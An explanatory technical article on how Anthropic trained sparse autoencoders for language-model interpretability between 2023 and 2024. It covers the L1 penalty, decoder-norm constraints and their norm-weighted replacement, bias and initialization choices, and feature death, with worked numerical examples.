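# Anthropic's L1 training recipe for sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2024

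## What a sparse autoencoder is and what a training recipe has to settle

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which people can often interpret more easily than the raw numbers. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by breaking them into parts people can understand. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used SAEs to extract thousands of features from a very small language model. Over the next eight months, Anthropic's interpretability team changed almost every part of how it trained SAEs but kept the L1 penalty. This term in the training loss is proportional to the sum of the feature activations, and it holds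 most features at zero on any given input.

### Neurons, superposition and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In MLP layers, each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to study such a layer is to collect, for each neuron, the texts on which it fires and look for what they have in common.

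A single neuron in a neural network often responds to inputs that have nothing obvious in common, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Inception v1, an older image model, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning its own mixture of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold far more that are almost perpendicular. Features that share neurons interfere with each other slightly, and the interference stays tolerable as long as few of them are active at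 once. Arabic and Russian features, for example, are good candidates for sharing neurons because a token is rarely in both languages.

If networks store features this way, the remedy is to look for directions rather than individual neurons. A dictionary is a list of directions, longer than the list of neurons, in which any activation vector the model produces is a weighted sum of a few entries. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, each activation vector gives 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. Only the assumption that nearly all the unknowns are zero narrows them down.

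Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mix of non-English languages. One team member also scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. On a scale that ran to 14, the median neuron scored 0 and the median band of feature activity scored 12. The gap is large, but it rests on one scorer and 162 features and neurons.

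Superposition remains a hypothesis, and in 2026 several researchers disputed it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, because ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made at least 99% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are already as sparse a basis as SAE features.

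These results weaken the case for needing a dictionary, but a good one would still have value. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Google DeepMind, 2024) points out that a faithful, sparse decomposition would be useful whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true. Anthropic's own team has nonetheless changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift over the previous year away from decomposing whole models and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits.

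### One pass through the network

An SAE has two layers of weights. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions. For an activation vector $x$,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d .$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are the encoder and decoder weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is one feature's activation, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. The 2023 version also subtracted $b_d$ from the input before encoding. Recent work such as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) still defines the method by this pair of equations. In Bricken and colleagues' main run, the encoder mapped 512 numbers to 4,096 feature activations, most of them zero, and the decoder mapped those to 512 numbers.

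A small example has two input dimensions and three features. The feature directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, each of length one. The encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. The input $(-3, -4)$ has dot products of −3, −4 and 5 with these directions. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the activations $(0, 0, 5)$. The decoder multiplies $d_3$ by 5 and returns $(-3, -4)$, reconstructing the input exactly from one active feature.

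The activations $(3, 4, 10)$ would also have produced a perfect copy, because $3d_1 + 4d_2 + 10d_3$ is $(-3, -4)$. The two answers are equally accurate, but the activations sum to 5 in the first and 17 in the second, which gives a reason to prefer the first.

The autoencoder is less accurate when two features are present together. Suppose feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 3 has strength 5, so that the input is $(-1, -4)$. The dot products are −1, −4 and 3.8. The encoder misses feature 1 and underestimates feature 3, and the decoder returns $(-2.28, -3.04)$. This error is called interference, and it is why the method depends on few features being active at once. Training can reduce interference by tilting the encoder's directions away from the decoder's and adjusting the biases, but a single linear step followed by ReLU cannot always eliminate it.

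### Four measurements

L0 is the number of features active on an input, averaged over many inputs. Both inputs above have an L0 of 1. L1 is the sum of the feature activations, here 5 and 3.8. Reconstruction error, or MSE, is the squared difference between input and output: zero for the first vector and $1.28^2 + 0.96^2 = 2.56$ for the second. (Some versions divide by the number of dimensions.)

Training minimises a weighted sum of the last two:

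$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how heavily the loss penalises activity. For the second input, the correct activations $(2, 0, 5)$ have no error and an L1 of 7, so their loss is $7\lambda$. The activations that the encoder produced have a loss of $2.56 + 3.8\lambda$, which is lower than $7\lambda$ when λ is above 0.8. Training with so high a λ would favour leaving feature 1 out.

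The fourth measurement, loss recovered, brings the language model back in. Researchers replace the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model carry on, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They compare the damage with what happens when they set the same activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss with reconstruction}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}} .$$

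Suppose the model's original loss is 3.0, and it rises to 4.0 when the layer's activations are replaced with zeros but only to 3.21 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 79% of the loss added by zeroing the layer. Bricken and colleagues reported this share for their main run, and 94.5% for a run with 131,072 features and a light L1 penalty. They warned that such percentages make the SAE look better than it is, because a model with a layer zeroed out is an especially bad baseline. A transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could score about as high.

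There is a tradeoff between an SAE's sparsity and its accuracy. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, an informal series of research notes, reported results for SAEs with 131,072 features on the MLP layer of a one-layer model. Raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced L0 from about 100 to about 20 and loss recovered from 98.3% to 91.4%. Which SAE is better depends on its intended use, and neither L0 nor loss recovered measures whether a person can understand the features.

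### Why L1 stands in for L0

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can't directly minimise L0, although L0 is the natural thing to penalise when the aim is to have few active features. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved very slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. But L0 counts active features, so lowering an activation from 5 to 4.99 doesn't change it. Its slope is zero everywhere except where an activation reaches zero, and there the count jumps, so there is no slope to follow.

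The L1 penalty has a slope that gradient descent can use. Each active feature adds λ to the loss per unit of activation, so the penalty pushes all active features down with the same force, whatever their size. A feature that contributes little to the reconstruction falls to zero, where ReLU holds it. A feature that contributes a lot stays active because removing it would increase the reconstruction error more than it would reduce the penalty, but its activation settles somewhat below its proper value, a bias known as shrinkage.

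### Where the method came from

Dictionary learning is much older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field's work on it dates from 1996. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed it in 2022 as one way to deal with superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture published an interim report on a very simple version. They built artificial data from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, trained a one-layer autoencoder on it with an L1 penalty, and found that the decoder recovered the directions. Their results on a real language model were less clear. Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on the sparse autoencoder while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several options.

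Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues pursued the same idea at the same time and published in 2023, shortly before Anthropic. Their recipe differed from Anthropic's in three ways that would matter later: they used one set of weights for both encoder and decoder, trained on about 10 million tokens rather than 8 billion, and did nothing about features that stopped activating. Both groups found interpretable features, which suggests that the basic idea doesn't depend on these details.

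Anthropic chose the autoencoder partly because a cleaner solution failed. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition by forcing their neurons to activate rarely, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss. This argument depends on cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, and doesn't carry over to an SAE, which trains on squared error.

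That left dictionary learning, for which much stronger algorithms than an autoencoder exist. The team tried several and had trouble with overfitting. It gives two reasons for preferring an autoencoder. The first is that an autoencoder scales easily to billions of examples, which the team thought necessary to catch the features of a model trained on varied text. The second is that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use. Given the input $(-1, -4)$ above, an exact solver would find the correct answer $(2, 0, 5)$ that the simple encoder missed. But finding the sparsest answer exactly is NP-hard in general, so a language model is surely not doing it in a single layer. An SAE's encoder looks much like an MLP layer and should have about the same powers. This second worry is reasonable, but the team does not claim to have observed the problem.

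### What a recipe has to settle

A training recipe has to settle several choices that the equations leave open. It must specify which function of the activations to penalize and the value of λ. It also needs a rule about decoder norms, the lengths of the decoder vectors. Without one, the network could make $d_3$ ten times longer and cut its activation from 5 to 0.5, producing the same output with a tenth of the penalty. Input scaling matters too, because doubling every input and every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 term, so the same λ gives the L1 term half as much weight relative to the error.

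A recipe has to specify the initial weights and biases, and whether the biases shift the input as well as the output. Some features will be dead, meaning they activate on none of a very large number of inputs and so receive no gradient that could revive them. The recipe has to prevent dead features, repair them or leave them dead. It also has to specify the choices that any neural network requires, such as the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and one peculiar to SAEs, which is whether λ stays fixed or grows during training.

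Anthropic didn't isolate the effect of each choice. Bricken and colleagues say that their modifications were made at different times and interact, and they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. Anthropic said something similar about its revised recipe of April 2024. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, written outside Anthropic, ranks the number of features first and resetting dead features second. A learning-rate trick that Anthropic's paper doesn't contain is third. This ranking is a guess, and it concerns a one-layer model.

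Anthropic's publications on the recipe appeared on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, whose index supplies the descriptions for June and September 2024:

- *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023): the original recipe, with an L1 penalty, decoder vectors of length one and resampling of dead features.
- *Circuits Updates* (January 2024): ghost gradients, an extra loss term that gives dead features a training signal.
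- *Circuits Updates* (February 2024): an account of why features die, a bug in the ghost gradients, and an experiment with a tanh penalty against shrinkage.
- *Circuits Updates* (March 2024): notice that several earlier improvements no longer help.
- *Circuits Updates* (April 2024): the revised recipe in full, with a norm-weighted L1 penalty.
- *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024): the revised recipe at work on Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features.
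- *Circuits Updates* (June 2024): an investigation of TopK and gated SAEs, two alternatives from other laboratories.
- *Circuits Updates* (August 2024): ways of evaluating how interpretable the features are.
- *Circuits Updates* (September 2024): a note on oversampling data in SAEs.
- *Circuits Updates* (January 2025): a new recipe with a JumpReLU activation and a tanh penalty in place of L1.

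## The L1 penalty and the length of the decoder vectors

An L1 penalty works only with a rule about the length of the decoder vectors, because the network could otherwise lower its loss without changing its output. In October 2023, Anthropic fixed the length of every decoder vector at one. In April 2024, it let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty instead.

### The October 2023 loss

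Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on this loss, with every decoder vector held at length one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad \lVert d_i \rVert_2 = 1 \text{ for every feature } i.$$

Here $X$ is the set of training activations, $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature activations, and $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_d$, the decoder vector of feature $i$.

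Values of λ can't be compared directly across Anthropic's publications. The formula Bricken and colleagues printed in October 2023 is slightly misleading, because they explain in a note that the squared error is a mean over the elements of the vector, while the L1 term is a sum. The April 2024 formula sums the squared errors. On a layer of 512 neurons the mean is 512 times smaller than the sum, so a λ of 5 in April's convention corresponds to about 0.01 in October's, before any difference in how the two recipes scale their inputs.

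When decoder vectors have unit length, a feature's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so a feature with activation 4 adds a vector twice as long as a feature with activation 2. When the lengths can vary, the length of the added vector is the activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector.

### What happens without the constraint

If λ is 5, a feature with activation 4 and a decoder vector of length 1 has an L1 penalty of 20. Halving its encoder weights and encoder bias halves its activation. If its decoder vector is also doubled, the feature still adds a vector of length 4 in the same direction, so the reconstruction is the same. The feature is active on the same inputs, so L0 is also the same, but the L1 penalty drops to 10.

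Nothing limits the factor to two. If the network divides every activation by $c$ and multiplies every decoder vector by $c$, the loss becomes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c} \sum_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ are the original activations. Lengthening the decoder tenfold therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. As $c$ grows the penalty fades towards zero, and the loss has no minimum at which training could come to rest. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, a paper from Google DeepMind, trace the problem to the L1 penalty's lack of invariance: two autoencoders that compute the same reconstruction from the same active features can have very different L1 costs.

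One might hope that training would never stumble on this trick. A model with a single feature shows that gradient descent heads straight for it. Suppose the feature is present with strength $s$, the encoder multiplies it by $e$, and the decoder vector points in the right direction and has length $r$. The activation is $es$, the reconstruction has length $ers$, and the loss is $(s - ers)^2 + \lambda es$. If the training steps are very small, $e$ and $r$ change at the rates

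$$\frac{de}{dt} = 2rs^2(1 - er) - \lambda s, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = 2es^2(1 - er).$$

Multiply the second equation by $2r$ and the first by $2e$, and subtract. The reconstruction terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(r^2 - e^2\right) = 2\lambda es .$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the feature is active, so the decoder keeps getting longer relative to the encoder. There is also no equilibrium, because the length $r$ stops growing only when $er = 1$, and at that point the penalty still reduces $e$.

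Researchers in sparse coding, the older field from which SAEs borrow their loss, dealt with the same problem long ago. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) states the classical problem with the same two terms, a squared error and an L1 penalty, and limits each dictionary vector to a length of at most one. It gives a different reason for the limit, which is to prevent a few vectors with large weights from dominating the reconstruction of an image.

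An upper limit on the length of each decoder vector is enough, because shortening a vector requires a larger activation and so raises the L1 cost. The decoder vector of a feature that helps the reconstruction will therefore grow to the limit. Anthropic suggested this looser constraint in its February 2024 notes. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues discuss the suggestion in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and say its one advantage is that the lengths can then help distinguish productive features from unproductive ones. They saw no reason for it to affect performance systematically, and for simplicity they kept the lengths at exactly one.

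### Why resetting the lengths misleads Adam

An ordinary gradient step changes a vector's length as well as its direction, so a fixed length has to be enforced. Bricken and colleagues first did this by resetting every decoder vector to length one after each step. This does little harm with plain gradient descent, but they were using Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large gradients and weights with small ones move by similar amounts. Both averages include the part of the gradient that would change the vector's length, but the reset then removes that part of the movement.

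The discarded part is not necessarily small. Because of shrinkage, a longer decoder vector would improve the reconstruction, so the error term keeps pushing the vector to get longer.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the decoder vector be $d = (0.8, 0.6)$, which has length one, and let its gradient be $g = (-1, -0.5)$. The gradient splits into a part parallel to $d$ and a part at right angles to it:

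$$(-1, -0.5) = (-0.88, -0.66) + (-0.12, 0.16).$$

Only the second part concerns the vector's direction. Since descent moves against the gradient, the vector's first coordinate should rise and its second should fall. But Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. Both signs here are negative, so Adam raises both coordinates by the same amount. With an unrealistically large step of 0.1, the vector goes from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.9, 0.7)$, and resetting its length gives about $(0.79, 0.61)$, which is a turn in the wrong direction.

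The fix is to remove the parallel part before Adam receives the gradient:

$$g' = g - (g \cdot d)\, d .$$

Adam now gets $(-0.12, 0.16)$ and moves the vector to $(0.9, 0.5)$. Rescaling it to length one gives about $(0.87, 0.49)$, which is a turn in the right direction. The rescaling is still needed because even a purely sideways step leaves the vector slightly too long.

The conflict is usually less severe than it looks from these numbers. Bricken and colleagues report that the fix gave a "small but real" reduction in total loss, and they put it last in a list of modifications ordered roughly by importance. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes a training loop that uses both parts of the method, rescaling the decoder columns after every iteration and adjusting the gradients to match what the optimizer uses. A practical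 guide by Stevens recommends the simple rescaling at every step.

### The April 2024 penalty

Anthropic's revised recipe drops the constraint and with it the need for any correction. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 .$$

The decoder vectors can have any length. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector before summing. This product is the length of $f_i d_i$, the vector that feature $i$ adds to the output. The 2023 penalty applied to the activations alone and relied on the constraint on decoder length to make their sizes meaningful. The new one directly penalizes how far each feature moves the reconstruction, however the network divides that distance between the activation and the decoder vector.

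The table gives four ways of producing the same contribution, with λ at 5.

| Activation | Decoder length | Length of contribution | Plain L1 cost | Norm-weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

The plain L1 penalty is twenty times as large for the first row as for the last, although the output is identical. The weighted penalty is 20 in every row. Templeton and colleagues used this loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, and they explain in a footnote that the extra factor stops the autoencoder from "cheating" the L1 penalty with small activations and large decoder weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues named the weighted penalty the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, or RI-L1, in *Jumping Ahead*.

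### The optimum stays where it was

Letting the decoder vectors vary in length does not allow a lower loss, because for every autoencoder with free decoder lengths there is another with unit-length decoder vectors and exactly the same loss.

The proof uses one property of ReLU. For any positive number $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

which mathematicians call positive homogeneity. Start from any autoencoder whose decoder vectors have lengths $r_i = \lVert d_i \rVert_2 > 0$. For each feature, multiply the encoder weights $w_i$ and the encoder bias by $r_i$, and divide the decoder vector by $r_i$. The new activation is

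$$f_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i w_i \cdot x + r_i b_{e,i}) = r_i f_i ,$$

and the new contribution to the output is

$$f_i' d_i' = (r_i f_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{r_i}\right) = f_i d_i .$$

The reconstruction is the same, so the squared error is too. The penalty on the new autoencoder is $\lambda \sum_i f_i' \cdot 1 = \lambda \sum_i r_i f_i$, which equals the original penalty. The two autoencoders have the same loss and the same active features on every input.

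A decoder vector of length zero needs separate treatment because it can't be divided by its length. Its feature adds nothing to the output or the L1 penalty, so it can be replaced with a feature that has a unit-length decoder vector and is never active because its encoder weights and bias are all zero.

Conversely, any autoencoder with unit-length decoder vectors already belongs to the larger family, and the two penalties are equal for it. The two problems therefore have the same lowest loss at any given λ, and their best solutions compute the same functions with different weights. Local minima correspond in the same way, provided that no decoder vector has shrunk to zero. The amount of shrinkage is also unchanged.

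The argument requires that no other term in the loss depend on the lengths. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step, would break the equivalence by penalizing long vectors directly, but the April recipe doesn't use it.

### What changes along the way

If the optimum is the same, any benefit of the April penalty has to come from how training reaches it. The algebra suggests several differences in that process, but not how much each one matters.

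Shorter decoder vectors change direction faster during training. A sideways step of 0.001 rotates a vector of length 1 by about 0.001 radians, and a vector of length 0.1 by about 0.01. Adam's steps depend only weakly on the size of the gradient, so at the same learning rate the shorter vector turns roughly ten times as fast. Under the 2023 constraint, all decoder vectors had the same length, so none turned faster for this reason. The April recipe starts them short, typically at about 0.1, with encoder weights to match. In the one-feature model, a good reconstruction needs $er$ to be close to 1, but it starts at only 0.01. The encoder weights and the decoder vector both have to grow, and the decoder vector turns more slowly as it gets longer. The effect is similar to giving each feature its own learning rate, which starts high while the feature's direction is still being learned and falls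 as the feature begins to contribute to the reconstruction.

The drift towards long decoder vectors also disappears. With the weighted penalty, the loss of the one-feature model is $(s - ers)^2 + \lambda ers$, and the same subtraction as before gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(r^2 - e^2\right) = 0 .$$

An encoder and decoder that start out equally long stay exactly equal in length only under plain gradient descent with tiny steps. Adam scales each weight's update separately, which will disturb the balance, but shortening one side and lengthening the other to compensate no longer lowers the loss.

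The new penalty also acts directly on the decoder. In the 2023 loss, the L1 term contained only activations, so its gradient acted on the encoder but not on $W_d$. The gradient of the new term with respect to $d_i$ is $\lambda f_i d_i / \lVert d_i \rVert_2$, which shrinks the vector with a strength that is fixed for a given activation. If a feature reduces the error by less than the penalty it adds, its activation and its decoder vector are now both pushed down. Because no step in training discards part of the gradient, Adam's running averages also reflect how the weights actually move.

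### Converting a trained autoencoder

Free lengths have a practical drawback. An activation of 0.4 on a decoder vector of length 10 does the same work as an activation of 4 on a vector of length 1, so the raw activations of different features are no longer comparable. Anthropic solves this after training by applying the rescaling from the proof to every feature:

$$W_e' = W_e \lVert W_d \rVert_2, \qquad b_e' = b_e \lVert W_d \rVert_2, \qquad W_d' = \frac{W_d}{\lVert W_d \rVert_2}, \qquad b_d' = b_d .$$

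Here $\lVert W_d \rVert_2$ is the list of decoder column lengths, one for each feature. The conversion multiplies each feature's encoder row and encoder bias by its column length, and divides its decoder column by the same length. The decoder bias is unchanged because it doesn't belong to any one feature. For the feature in the last row of the table, the conversion multiplies the encoder weights and bias by 10 and divides the decoder vector by 10, which brings the activation from 0.4 back to 4.

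Anthropic said it did this to simplify its analysis code. The converted model makes the same predictions as the original, with no further training. Templeton and colleagues use the same convention. They define a feature's activation in Claude 3 Sonnet as the product $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$, and its direction as the decoder vector divided by its length. Anyone who ranks features by activation strength, or sets a feature to a chosen value to change the model's behaviour, needs to know which of the two scales a set of weights uses.

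The conversion needs no other changes only because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the activation function had a threshold above zero, the threshold would also need to be multiplied by the decoder vector's length. A rule that keeps only the largest activations could select different features after the rescaling, because rescaling can change their order.

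### The evidence for the change

Anthropic wrote that it believed the new penalty and the unconstrained decoder vector lengths were "the most important change we made" since *Towards Monosemanticity*. It did not publish a comparison of two runs that differ only in this change. The April recipe also changed the starting weights, the biases, the input scaling, the learning-rate schedule and how λ grows during training.

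Anthropic reported results only for all the changes together. With a large number of features, the old setup often ended with a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones. With the new setup, the loss fell consistently as the number of features grew, up to several million. These improvements could come from any one of the changes or from several together. The derivation rules out one explanation, since it shows that letting the decoder vectors vary in length doesn't allow the autoencoder to represent anything better. Anthropic's belief must therefore be about how training behaves, which only experiments can test.

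The closest outside test is in *Jumping Ahead*, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 9B. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Each SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens. One version used the plain L1 penalty with unit-length decoder vectors and needed dead features to be resampled. The other used the norm-weighted penalty with free lengths and no resampling. Both versions included two of April's other changes, initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raising λ gradually over the first 10,000 steps.

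The two versions reached a similar tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, but differed in how many features were dead. At layer 20, around 40% of the features in the plain L1 version were dead (active on fewer than one token in ten million) despite resampling. The weighted version didn't need resampling to avoid this problem. The penalty wasn't the only difference between them, because the weighted version also started with shorter decoder vectors and let an auxiliary loss term train the decoder. Still, the comparison suggests that weighting the penalty makes training simpler and more reliable without making the finished autoencoder more accurate at a given sparsity.

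Rajamanoharan had described the result a little less favourably in the online discussion of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A reader had asked about dropping the unit-length constraint, mentioning that this gave a slight speedup and avoided some awkward code. Rajamanoharan replied that the weighted penalty removed the need for both the constraint and the resampling, but gave a marginally worse tradeoff than the original loss. He thought it might still be worthwhile because it left an ordinary neural network training loop. He added that this held only when both versions had April's other improvements. Someone comparing the full April recipe with the full 2023 recipe could easily credit the penalty with gains that came from the starting weights or the gradual increase in λ.

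The JumpReLU SAEs introduced in *Jumping Ahead* use a penalty that counts active features instead of an L1 penalty, so making the decoder vectors longer doesn't reduce it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained these SAEs with unit-length decoder vectors, then found that removing the constraint did not change the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Free lengths apparently bring no general gain in accuracy, at least in that design.

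None of these tests uses the kind of autoencoder that Anthropic trained. Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides which features are active, and a change to the penalty could matter more where it acts on the whole encoder. There is much less outside evidence on standard ReLU autoencoders. The reader's slight speedup is also an anecdote about Gated SAEs. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for the open-source library SAELens, covers standard autoencoders with an adjustable L1 coefficient alongside newer designs, but the availability of an option doesn't show that it trains better than another. The field also hasn't settled on letting the decoder vectors vary in length. Stevens's guide takes its gradient clipping from Anthropic's later recipe but keeps the unit-length constraint of the earlier one.

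The missing experiment would be simple to run. It needs two standard ReLU autoencoders with the same starting directions, data, λ and schedule, one with unit-length decoder vectors and the gradient parallel to them removed, the other with free lengths and the weighted penalty. A third run, with the weighted penalty and decoder vectors that start at length one, would show how much of any difference comes from the shorter starting lengths in the second run. Because the two losses give the same value for any autoencoder after conversion, they would be directly comparable, which is rare for changes to a training objective. Anthropic did not report this experiment when it replaced the recipe, and its January 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread again says that the team had not extensively ablated its decisions.

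## Biases, initialization and the scaling of inputs

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe changed the biases, the starting weights and the units of the data and the error, as well as the penalty. Below, $n$ is the input dimension and $m$ is the number of features.

| | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | $x - b_d$ | $x$ |
| Decoder bias $b_d$ at the start | geometric median of the data | zero |
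| Encoder weights at the start | random, independent of the decoder | transpose of the decoder |
| Decoder vectors at the start | random, length 1 | random, one common length from 0.05 to 1 |
| Input scaling | none given | mean length $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Squared error | mean over the $n$ elements | sum over the $n$ elements |

### The pre-encoder bias

The 2023 encoder subtracted the decoder's bias from its input:

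$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d .$$

The decoder adds $b_d$ back at the end, so the features only have to describe how an activation differs from $b_d$. Bricken and colleagues rank this pre-encoder bias first among their modifications.

Anthropic collected activations after the language model's ReLU, so no coordinate was negative and the average activation was not zero. An autoencoder with no output bias would need features that are active on almost every token to reconstruct that average, and each would add to the L1 penalty whenever it was active.

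Anthropic initialized $b_d$ to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. A few extreme activations move the geometric median much less than they move the mean. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, which for the values 1, 2 and 30 is 2, while the mean is 11.

The evidence for the pre-encoder bias came from toy problems. Prompted by observations from Marius Hobbhahn, the team found that its autoencoder didn't produce the "bounce plot", a pattern the team had described earlier, until they added a learned bias at both the input and the output. The published account doesn't separate the effects of the two biases, which matters because only the output bias lets the autoencoder compute something new.

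### Why the subtraction adds no expressive power

Multiplying out the encoder's input gives

$$W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d).$$

The 2023 autoencoder subtracts the decoder bias $b_d$ from its input. Because $W_e b_d$ is the same for every input, changing the encoder bias from $b_e$ to $b_e - W_e b_d$ gives an equivalent autoencoder without the subtraction, with everything else unchanged. Conversely, adding $W_e b_d$ to the encoder bias converts an April 2024 autoencoder to the 2023 form. The two versions have identical feature activations and reconstructions on every input, and therefore the same loss.

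Suppose a feature has encoder weights $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and an encoder bias of zero, and let $b_d = (10, 0)$. On the input $(9, 1)$, the 2023 encoder subtracts $b_d$ and computes $(-0.6, 0.8)\cdot(-1, 1) = 1.4$. Without the subtraction, the encoder bias would have to be 6 to give the same result, $-5.4 + 0.8 + 6 = 1.4$.

Rajamanoharan (2024) points out this equivalence in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a set of Google DeepMind research notes, and concludes that any effect of the pre-encoder bias must come from training dynamics.

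### What the subtraction does during training

To match a 2023 autoencoder at the start of training, an autoencoder that doesn't subtract $b_d$ from its input needs encoder biases that depend on the data, such as the 6 above. The April recipe starts them at zero. If the data cluster around $(10, 0)$, the example feature's value before the ReLU is then near −6 on every input, so the ReLU outputs zero and the feature receives no gradient. With the subtraction and $b_d$ near the center of the data, the feature would be active on about half the inputs.

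Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how often this happens. They define $\gamma$ as the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. With random weights and zero biases, the share of features that no input can activate is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

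where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. At $\gamma = 1$ the share is about one in 100,000. At $\gamma = 3$ it is 8%, and at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it is 39%. The limit is 50%, because about half of all random directions point away from the mean.

Their experiments mostly used TopK autoencoders, in which features can also die by never ranking among the largest activations. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. The problem was mild on language models. GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, and they could train an autoencoder with no dead features for every language model they tested. Starting the biases at zero was therefore probably a much smaller risk for Anthropic than it would have been for someone studying proteins.

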